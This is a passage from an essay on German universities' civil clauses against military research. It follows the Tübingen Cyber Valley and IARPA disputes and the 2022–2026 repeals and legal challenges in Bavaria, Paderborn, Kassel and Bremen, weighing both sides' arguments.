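The city had some power because it owned building land in the park and could attach conditions to a sale. In October 2019, when Bosch wanted to build a research campus there, the Left Party's group on the city council proposed leasing the land instead of selling it and applying the civil clause to the plot, along with conditions on wages and affordable housing. Palmer answered that this would immediately end Bosch's plans, according to a newspaper report that Marischka and Wetzel quote. The proposal was still the most practical idea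 in the dispute, because a land contract could have bound a company, which the university's statute could not do.

The university supported Amazon. In Universität Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019), the rector, Bernd Engler, warned that turning the company away would send a devastating signal to AI researchers well beyond Germany. He urged the council to keep Amazon's taxes and warehouse pay out of the decision.

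The council approved the sale on 14 November 2019. Palmer (2020) reports in *Neujahrsrede von Oberbürgermeister Boris Palmer* that 22 of the 41 members entitled to vote were in favour, and that the city had never before needed police to secure a council vote. During the meeting, an activist read aloud from a Bundeswehr paper that described dual-use products and the latest civilian research as the key to affordable military AI. Police led him out. A court later fined one protester €1,500 for trespass, and two others accepted penalty orders.

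Amazon opened its AI research centre in the park in February 2023. By then the protests had largely died down, partly because the vote had settled the most concrete issue in dispute and partly because of the pandemic.

### How much of the protest was about the military?

Many people who opposed Amazon had concerns other than drones. In a local newspaper's poll, 74 per cent rejected the company as a bad fit for Tübingen. Palmer, who supported the sale, agreed that Amazon avoided taxes, paid many of its workers badly, had too much market power and harmed local shops. Other residents feared higher rents. The students' complaints about corporate influence concerned the university's independence and would have applied equally to a company with no military customers.

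Palmer also noted that Bosch's planned centre, with 700 jobs, was seven times the size of Amazon's but drew little criticism. He concluded that the quarrel was about Amazon itself. His argument is convincing on housing, because Bosch would have put much more pressure on rents. It is less relevant to the military objection, because Bosch is not among the companies that DFG-VK lists as active in the arms business, while Amazon was competing for a Pentagon contract for cloud services and AI worth up to $10 billion.

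### Marischka's argument about machine vision

Christoph Marischka, a political scientist active in IMI, set out the military objection in detail on the day of the first rally. In *Das Cyber Valley in Tübingen und die Transformation zum Rüstungsstandort*, he argued that if Cyber Valley met its goals, the region would become a centre of the arms industry whatever the people involved intended.

Marischka's argument started from machine vision, which lets a computer recognise objects and movements in images. Drones need it to steer themselves, and Tübingen researchers had already worked for years on autonomous landing, route planning and swarms. Marischka accepted that their motives were probably scientific and commercial, but he expected the armed forces to be the first to use the results.

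The rest of the argument is that the results would reach the military through start-ups. Cyber Valley encouraged researchers to found companies, and military customers were close by. In April 2018 the technology park's site in nearby Reutlingen opened a start-up centre whose partners included Airbus Defence and Space, which supplied the Bundeswehr with drones. The Bundeswehr had also created a Cyber Innovation Hub to look for useful start-ups.

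Marischka expected a new federal agency, now known as the Cyberagentur, to provide further money. The coalition agreement of March 2018 announced the agency, to be led jointly by the defence and interior ministries. Early plans gave it about 70 staff and perhaps half a billion euros for research on information technology, including AI and machine vision. Its model was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A civil clause is hard to apply to such an agency because one of its two ministries is civilian and its research is likely to be dual-use.

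The editor of the local newspaper, the Schwäbisches Tagblatt, dismissed all this as scaremongering. He wrote that a bread knife remains a bread knife even if somebody kills with it. The comparison works for a published method of recognising objects, which anyone can use for anything, but less well for what Marischka feared, a start-up adapting the method to an army's drone.

A bigger problem with Marischka's case is that, like the test of possible use, it would apply to almost any machine vision group with start-ups nearby. He also named no Tübingen result that had already been used in a weapon. DFG-VK concedes that final proof would come only when it was too late to act, which may be true but makes the prediction hard to test.

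### The replies from Amazon and Cyber Valley

Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, told the Schwäbisches Tagblatt in May 2018 that Cyber Valley's members did not support any military use of AI. Marischka, who reports the remark, called it dishonest because ZF was a member. Amazon's later bid for the Pentagon contract makes the remark look even less honest. Cyber Valley's coordinator, Tamara Almeyda, made the narrower and more defensible claim that "we do no military research".

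In *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste*, Marischka (2020) responded that the critics had rarely alleged arms research in the strict sense. They objected to building up a militarily useful field with companies that also served the military, and to commercialising the results as fast as possible. Almeyda's statement, even if accurate, did not address these objections.

Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026), a retrospective for the network's tenth anniversary, includes accounts by two Tübingen professors. Philipp Hennig, who works on machine learning, arrived for a lecture in 2018 to find the building occupied and slowly realised that the banners had something to do with him. He admits that the researchers had never tried to explain their work to the town because it had not occurred to them that anyone would want to know. He found the following weeks very stressful but is grateful for them. Many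 computer science students were indifferent at first but became engaged once they had to choose between their professors and their fellow students. Hennig treats the conflict mainly as a failure of communication and does not discuss whether military users might want the research.

Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist who had contributed to a 2012 book on Tübingen's civil clause, remembers the occupation as polite and cooperative. The occupiers cleared away their sleeping bags so she could hold an event on discrimination by algorithms. In her view, they expressed general fears about AI but made no concrete demands, although she mentions calls for more transparency about possible weapons research. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik cite a list of demands that the occupiers published on 1 December 2018, which included a strong civil clause. The university could have acted on that demand, for instance by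 adopting a review procedure like the one in Darmstadt.

### The Public Advisory Board

Cyber Valley instead set up a Public Advisory Board, an independent committee that examines the ethical and social implications of the network's research. At first its tasks included reviewing project proposals and making recommendations. Ammicht Quinn, its spokesperson, says the board did not see itself as a moral control body and mainly pressed for more interdisciplinary research.

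The board's recommendations could persuade researchers to change a proposal, but nothing in her description suggests that the board could block one. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, it also would not see the companies' own research, which troubled members of the Green group on the city council, who had helped to initiate the board. It could therefore comment on a university group's vision project but not on Amazon's use of similar technology a few hundred metres away.

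### The IARPA case

In April 2020 IMI reported that a Cyber Valley research group named MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) as a source of funding. MICrONS was a programme of IARPA, the joint research agency of the US intelligence services, including those of the armed forces.

MICrONS was an attempt to reverse-engineer part of the brain. Its researchers planned to record about 100,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, along with roughly a billion connections between them, and to derive better algorithms for artificial neural networks. A child can learn to recognise dogs after seeing one, and IARPA hoped to close the gap between this ability and the image recognition systems of the time, which needed thousands of examples.

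Universität Tübingen's public project database has two entries for its part in *IARPA-MICrONS*. The first covers work by Matthias Bethge's group from 15 July 2017 to 14 July 2019, and the second runs from the following day to 14 January 2021. The group was to analyse images of brain activity, help combine them with electron microscope data and develop learning algorithms inspired by neuroscience. To build more robust vision systems, it also worked on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

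The money came through Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, which led one of the programme's three teams. Fabian Sinz was a more direct link between the project and Cyber Valley. He had worked in the Baylor laboratory before coming to Tübingen in 2018 to lead the Cyber Valley group "Neuronal Intelligence", which also listed MICrONS among its funders.

Critics charged that the university had breached its own civil clause. Marischka's best evidence is a 2014 presentation in which IARPA described the programme to prospective applicants as applied research for the intelligence services. IARPA had chosen "scene parsing", breaking a complex scene down into objects and events, as the test of success, partly because the task had many applications in intelligence work.

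The university and Sinz replied in the Reutlinger General-Anzeiger, a regional newspaper that Marischka quotes. Sinz called the project free basic research and said he had no interest in working for an intelligence service and could put everything his group did on the internet. The university had reviewed the project before the funding began and found it unobjectionable. It considered the results not *directly* usable for intelligence or military purposes. Its spokesman went further and said that no intelligence service could use any of it.

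The spokesman's version is not credible, because IARPA funded the work expecting to use it. The university's more careful wording is plausible, since a statistical model of a mouse's visual cortex is far from being a surveillance system. Bremen used the same defence for its Pentagon grant. It is less clear whether Sinz's group could publish freely. IARPA's standard terms required researchers to submit papers in advance and gave the agency a right to object, though individual contracts could differ. The group said it could choose what, when and where to publish.

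Whether the project breached the clause depends on whether it is judged by the researchers' purpose or the funder's. The researchers wanted to understand vision, which is a peaceful aim, but IARPA wanted an advantage for American intelligence, which is harder to call peaceful, though not simply military. Because Tübingen's clause does not mention funders and uses the word "should", calling the project a clear breach goes too far. A stronger complaint is that the university made this judgement internally, and the public learned of the review only after critics had found the funding.

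Left Party members of the federal parliament then put 24 questions to the government, including whether IARPA's funding contradicted the clause and whether a university's internal approval was enough in such cases. The government replied on 24 June 2020 in *Engagement ausländischer Geheimdienste beim Cyber Valley bei Tübingen* (paper 19/20366). It said it had no part in Cyber Valley, although it was funding the Tübingen AI Center, a partner in the region's AI network, with about €14.7 million for 2018 to 2022. It acknowledged that a foreign intelligence service's involvement in university research carried an abstract risk of leaks, sabotage or influence on the findings.

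The government gave no opinion on the clause itself. It explained that universities conduct research on their own responsibility under state law and state supervision, and that this includes drawing up civil clauses and keeping to them. That left the decision with the university, which had already approved the project, and with Baden-Württemberg, which had founded Cyber Valley and was paying for most of it.

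## Repeals, bans and the defence of the clauses, 2022 to December 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 increased opposition to the civil clauses. Bavaria banned them by law in 2024, and its constitutional court did not decide whether the ban infringes the universities' right to govern themselves. In 2026 the academic senates in Paderborn and Kassel weakened their clauses. Kassel's senate did so against the wishes of a large majority in a student ballot. By December 2026 even the science senator in Bremen, where the first clause originated, wanted to abolish it.

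### The new language of security research

Three days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz declared a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point, and announced a special fund of €100 billion for the Bundeswehr. The engineering academy acatech questioned in 2022 whether Germany should keep civilian and military research strictly apart, and EFI, the federal government's expert commission on research and innovation, did the same in 2024. The German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments, published a position paper on science and security in 2025.

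The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), an association of 272 universities, based its own position on the council's definition. *Zur sicherheitsrelevanten Forschung und Entwicklung an Hochschulen* (2026), an HRK resolution of 28 April, defines security-relevant research as any research that contributes to the security and resilience of society. This includes military research as well as work on disinformation, medicine for emergencies and the causes of conflict. The broader term blurs the distinction between civilian and military work, on which civil clauses depend.

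The rectors insisted that each university decide for itself what it contributes to security, and they did not call for the repeal of civil clauses. Where security-related research conflicts with a clause, they recommended an open debate across the university about its shared values in a changed geopolitical situation.

### Bavaria's ban and the court's decision

Bavaria's law to promote the Bundeswehr, passed in July 2024 and in force for universities from 1 August, forbids them to restrict research to civilian uses and allows the military use of research results. It also contains a general rule that universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr. A stricter rule obliged a university to cooperate if the Bundeswehr applied for this and the state's science ministry found it necessary for national security.

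A trade union and many other applicants challenged the law through a *Popularklage*, a procedure that lets anyone ask Bavaria's constitutional court to review a state law. On 3 March 2026, the court upheld the general rule on cooperation but struck down the stricter one. It summarised its reasons in a press release, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). Only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, so Bavaria had no power to impose such a duty. For that reason, the rule also violated the academic freedom guaranteed by Bavaria's own constitution.

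The applicants won on narrow grounds. The court objected to a state parliament making the rule and did not decide whether a federal law could impose the same duty.

The court also did not decide whether the ban on civil clauses is constitutional. It held this part of the challenge inadmissible because the applicants had not adequately shown how the ban could violate a fundamental right. As the court read it, the ban only stops a university from using a civil clause to keep an invention's owner from putting it to military use. It does not allow the armed forces to take other people's results without permission. On this reading, the ban widens the individual researcher's freedom.

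The applicants had also complained that universities could no longer limit their own research to non-military subjects. The court replied that only an institution with a right to academic self-government could make this complaint, and no university or faculty was among the applicants. A university or faculty could still do so, but it would have to challenge the state that funds it.

Some accounts misreport the decision. *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)*, a guide to the Paderborn dispute by the student union AStA der Universität Paderborn, wrongly says the court ruled that states may ban the clauses. The newspaper junge Welt wrote that the court had rejected all the other objections. The court did examine the complaints about schools and found them baseless, but it never examined whether the ban infringes self-government.

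The part of the decision about schools is nevertheless relevant to the older dispute over academic freedom. The court allowed Bundeswehr officers to take part in lessons on security policy, citing federal case law under which the armed forces and their ability to function have constitutional rank. This reasoning makes it harder to argue that the constitution's commitment to peace justifies excluding military research.

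### North Rhine-Westphalia and the vote in Paderborn

North Rhine-Westphalia had dropped the clause from its higher education act before the war, effective 1 October 2019. By ver.di's count, this left only Bremen and Thuringia with a clause in state law. Unlike Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia did not ban universities from keeping their own clauses. Paderborn's student parliament responded in November 2019 by demanding one in the university's basic statute. By 2026 the statute had one, stating that research, teaching, study and knowledge transfer were "exclusively committed to civilian and peaceful purposes".

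The academic senate changed this sentence on 8 July 2026. The version proposed a few days earlier read: "The University of Paderborn contributes to a peaceful and democratic society." *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn, 2026), a protest that the student parliament adopted two weeks after the vote, reports that the final wording reached the senate only shortly before the decision. It was presented as a text agreed by all the university's non-professorial academic staff, but according to the student parliament it came from a list of suggestions by staff representatives in one faculty. The students considered the new text so weak that it amounted to abolishing the clause.

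The university's leadership, which had proposed the change, mainly argued that civil clauses are unconstitutional. The student parliament objected that this argument relied on the opinion of an in-house employment lawyer and that nobody had consulted a constitutional expert. The Bavarian decision gives the leadership's argument some support, because the court said that banning the clauses benefits individual researchers. But the court was applying Bavaria's constitution and did not rule on whether a university may adopt a clause. Lawyers have disagreed about that question since at least 2009, so an employment lawyer's opinion was a weak basis for treating it as settled.

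There were also political and financial reasons to act. The AStA at Paderborn University attributed the proposal to the new security debate, the recommendations of the Science and Humanities Council and a planned state higher education act that emphasised Germany's defence capability. The AStA warned that a university with a strict clause might lose access to publicly funded dual-use projects. This risk is more concrete than the constitutional argument, which the student parliament suspected was a pretext.

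### Kassel rewrites its clause

The fullest public dispute took place in Kassel. The university's student-initiated 2013 clause followed Darmstadt's almost word for word. It committed the university to exclusively peaceful goals and directed research towards civilian use, "in particular the development and optimisation of technical systems". According to *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of Zivile Universität Kassel, a staff alliance that defends the clause, researchers whose project breached it received no additional university money. This is a modest penalty, but most clauses provide for less.

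The new draft committed the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy. Researchers and teachers were to recognise how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses of their work, and to act responsibly to contribute to peaceful coexistence. The university would support them through "an orderly procedure", which the draft did not describe.

Just before the final vote, Hog (2026) noted in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that the new version of Kassel's clause no longer expressly excluded military research and instead appealed to researchers' own responsibility. In Elena Bertram's terms, Kassel was replacing a civil clause with a peace clause, which can allow weapons research meant to deter war.

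#### The campaign before the vote

A change to Universität Kassel's basic statute needs two votes in the senate. In the first, in June 2026, a majority backed the draft. The second was planned for early July, but the university had published the new wording only a few weeks before that date, and after protests the senate postponed the decision to 4 November. The presidential board then invited staff and students to two discussions in October, announced in *Responsibility and Science*. This was close to the open debate that the Rectors' Conference had recommended in April.

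The student union also organised a ballot, in which 82 per cent of voters chose to keep the clause. Neither Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), the staff alliance's press release, nor the education union GEW Hessen gives the turnout. Without it, the result doesn't show how many of Kassel's roughly 21,000 students cared about the question.

The staff alliance's petition is also difficult to interpret because its signatories included supporters from outside the university. It had 876 signatures by 3 November, according to GEW Hessen, and nearly 50 were from professors. Even if all of these professors held regular chairs in Kassel, they would be about 15 per cent of the university's 319 professors.

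Professors mattered most because they hold 9 of the 17 seats in the senate, while other academic staff hold 3, students 3, and administrative and technical staff 2. Zivile Universität Kassel called this undemocratic, since professors are by far the smallest group. But German constitutional case law requires professors to have the decisive say in matters of research, so the arrangement was not unique to Kassel. The same kind of senate had also adopted the clause in 2013.

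The alliance wanted to strengthen the clause as well as keep it. It proposed extending the clause to knowledge transfer, meaning the university's exchanges with business, politics and civil society, and requiring a poll of the whole university before any future change. Its most far-reaching demand was an elected ethics commission with its own budget. The commission would be independent of the senate and the presidential board, and its decisions would bind the university.

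Such a commission could have stopped projects, whereas Darmstadt's can only advise. This would have answered the old criticism that nobody enforces the clauses. But it would also have restricted individual researchers much more than the existing clause did, and the commission's first refusal would probably have led to a lawsuit. The alliance could have avoided some of this risk by asking for binding disclosure or a compulsory review instead of a binding verdict.

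#### The decision and the occupation

On 4 November the senate voted for the change, as dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reported the same day. About 400 people demonstrated during the meeting. Students also occupied a lecture hall, which police cleared early the next morning. Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026) describes this as the end of a brief occupation. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, Kaya's *Kassels Studierende stellen sich gegen die Kriegsmaschine* (2026) accuses the university's management of having the protest cleared by force instead of engaging with the criticism.

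Stephan Theobald, the senate's speaker, explained his reasons a week later in *Zivilklausel*, an episode of Universität Kassel's podcast. Theobald is a professor of hydraulic engineering who has never done arms research and does not intend to. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for the senate.

His first reason was that people inside the university, and especially outside it, had mistaken the clause for a ban on arms research. He thought the basic statute could only make appeals to researchers, not bind them, because the Basic Law leaves them free to choose their topics. He added that the same freedom would protect him if a future minister told him to stop studying climate change.

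Theobald's comparison is legally sound, but it does not explain why the university had to give up the civilian aim. If the problem was that people mistook an appeal for a prohibition, the senate could have added a sentence saying that the clause did not bind individual researchers. Freiburg did something similar in 2014, when it included a reservation for freedom of research in its clause.

### Bremen's clause comes under attack

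Bremen has the strictest civil clause law of any German state. On 3 December 2026, a month after the Kassel vote, the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP announced at a joint press conference there that they wanted to abolish the clause and would take legal action against it. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who heads the state's science department, also wants to abolish the clause. In 2015 Müller had put forward the motion to write it into the higher education act.

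Her change of position may matter more than the lawsuit, because a court case could take years, while parliament can repeal the act as soon as a majority wants to. After a repeal, the university's academic senate could decide freely whether to keep its own clause, which dates from 1986 and did not depend on the act. A lawsuit would test whether a state may require its universities to adopt a civil clause, which is a different question from the one the Bavarian court left open.

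### Can research still be civilian?

Theobald's second reason was that the old clause ignored dual use. A thermal camera on a drone can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack. He argued that the camera itself is neither civilian nor military. In some fields the distinction remains clear, but in many it depends entirely on the later use. The HRK goes further, arguing that "dual use" is losing its value as a category because almost any research could have applications in security or defence.

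Stefan Stache, who represents the trade union list in Kassel's senate, answered the argument in the staff alliance's press release. He said it is nothing new that armies can use civilian goods, and that the purpose of the research and teaching is what counts, which can still be civilian or military.

The two sides partly agree. Theobald accepts that some cases are clear, and Stache accepts that civilian products can end up being used by the military. Both can agree that research on a better heat sensor has no particular military purpose, while a contract to make the sensor pick out soldiers for a combat drone does. They disagree about whether the clear cases justify keeping a civil clause.

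On this point Stache has the better argument. Dual use is a strong objection to a clause about possible uses, like Bremen's 1986 text, but a weaker one to Kassel's old clause, which concerned researchers' aims. The senate could have kept the rule for projects with an evident military purpose and sent the doubtful ones to the new procedure, but the draft removed the rule for both.

The HRK itself also recommends follow-up funding for projects that begin as purely civilian research and later develop a security-relevant component. This recommendation depends on people being able to make the distinction, because whoever awards the money has to recognise when a project has stopped being purely civilian.

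The European Union may soon make such judgements more common. Its research framework programme has so far funded only civilian work, but the EU is discussing whether to partly open the next one, FP10, to dual-use research. The HRK, which reported the plan in April 2026, asked for transparent funding rules that create no false incentives in the competition for grants. If the EU does open FP10, a university with a civil clause could tell less about a project's purpose from its funder, because the same programme could pay for both civilian and dual-use work.

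### Competitiveness, money and secrecy

Opponents of the clauses also warn that Germany is falling behind, and some, including the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, see the clauses as a disadvantage in international competition. As the student committee (AStA) of Paderborn University summarises this view, the clauses cast suspicion on whole fields of research and make German technology less competitive.

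The clauses are unlikely to have had a large effect, because no university in the best-documented cases up to 2017 used its clause to reject military funding. They could still have discouraged sponsors from asking, as Theobald's remark about the clauses' reputation outside the university suggests. But opponents cannot easily argue both that a clause is only an appeal and that it seriously holds back German technology. The effect would grow if the clauses began to exclude universities from large new programmes, as the students in Paderborn expected.

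Defenders of the clauses see the same money as a danger. GEW Hessen argued that universities increasingly depend on third-party funding, which lets political and economic interests influence what they research and teach. Kassel's staff alliance said northern Hesse is already an important centre of the arms industry and is still expanding. Stache added that the university's focus on sustainability attracts staff and students, and that the clause was part of this profile. This is a competitiveness argument for keeping the clause, though he gave no figures on how many people come to Kassel for that reason.

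Secrecy also worries defenders of the clauses, including Scientists for Future, a network of researchers that began as support for the climate protests. The HRK favours more security research, but it too expects restricted access to buildings and rooms, stricter IT security, a greater risk of espionage and effects on publishing. A doctoral student who cannot publish a thesis chapter has little to show a future employer, and the HRK wants universities to clarify how young researchers can use security-related work to advance their careers.

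The rectors suggest shared facilities, or "innovation hubs", where researchers from several universities could choose to do such work. This would keep the guarded rooms off most campuses. It would also make a civil clause harder to apply, because a professor could do the military part of a project at a hub the clause does not cover, much as Tübingen's researchers worked with institutes and companies outside their university's clause.

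These arguments rarely mention AI. The Rectors' Conference does not mention it, and the usual examples are thermal cameras, navigation systems and robotic arms. The new wording in Kassel still affects AI research. The old clause specifically mentioned the development and optimisation of technical systems, which would include training a vision model to recognise military targets. The draft that passed the first vote contained no such passage, so researchers would decide whether to take on that work mainly by their own view of what serves peace.
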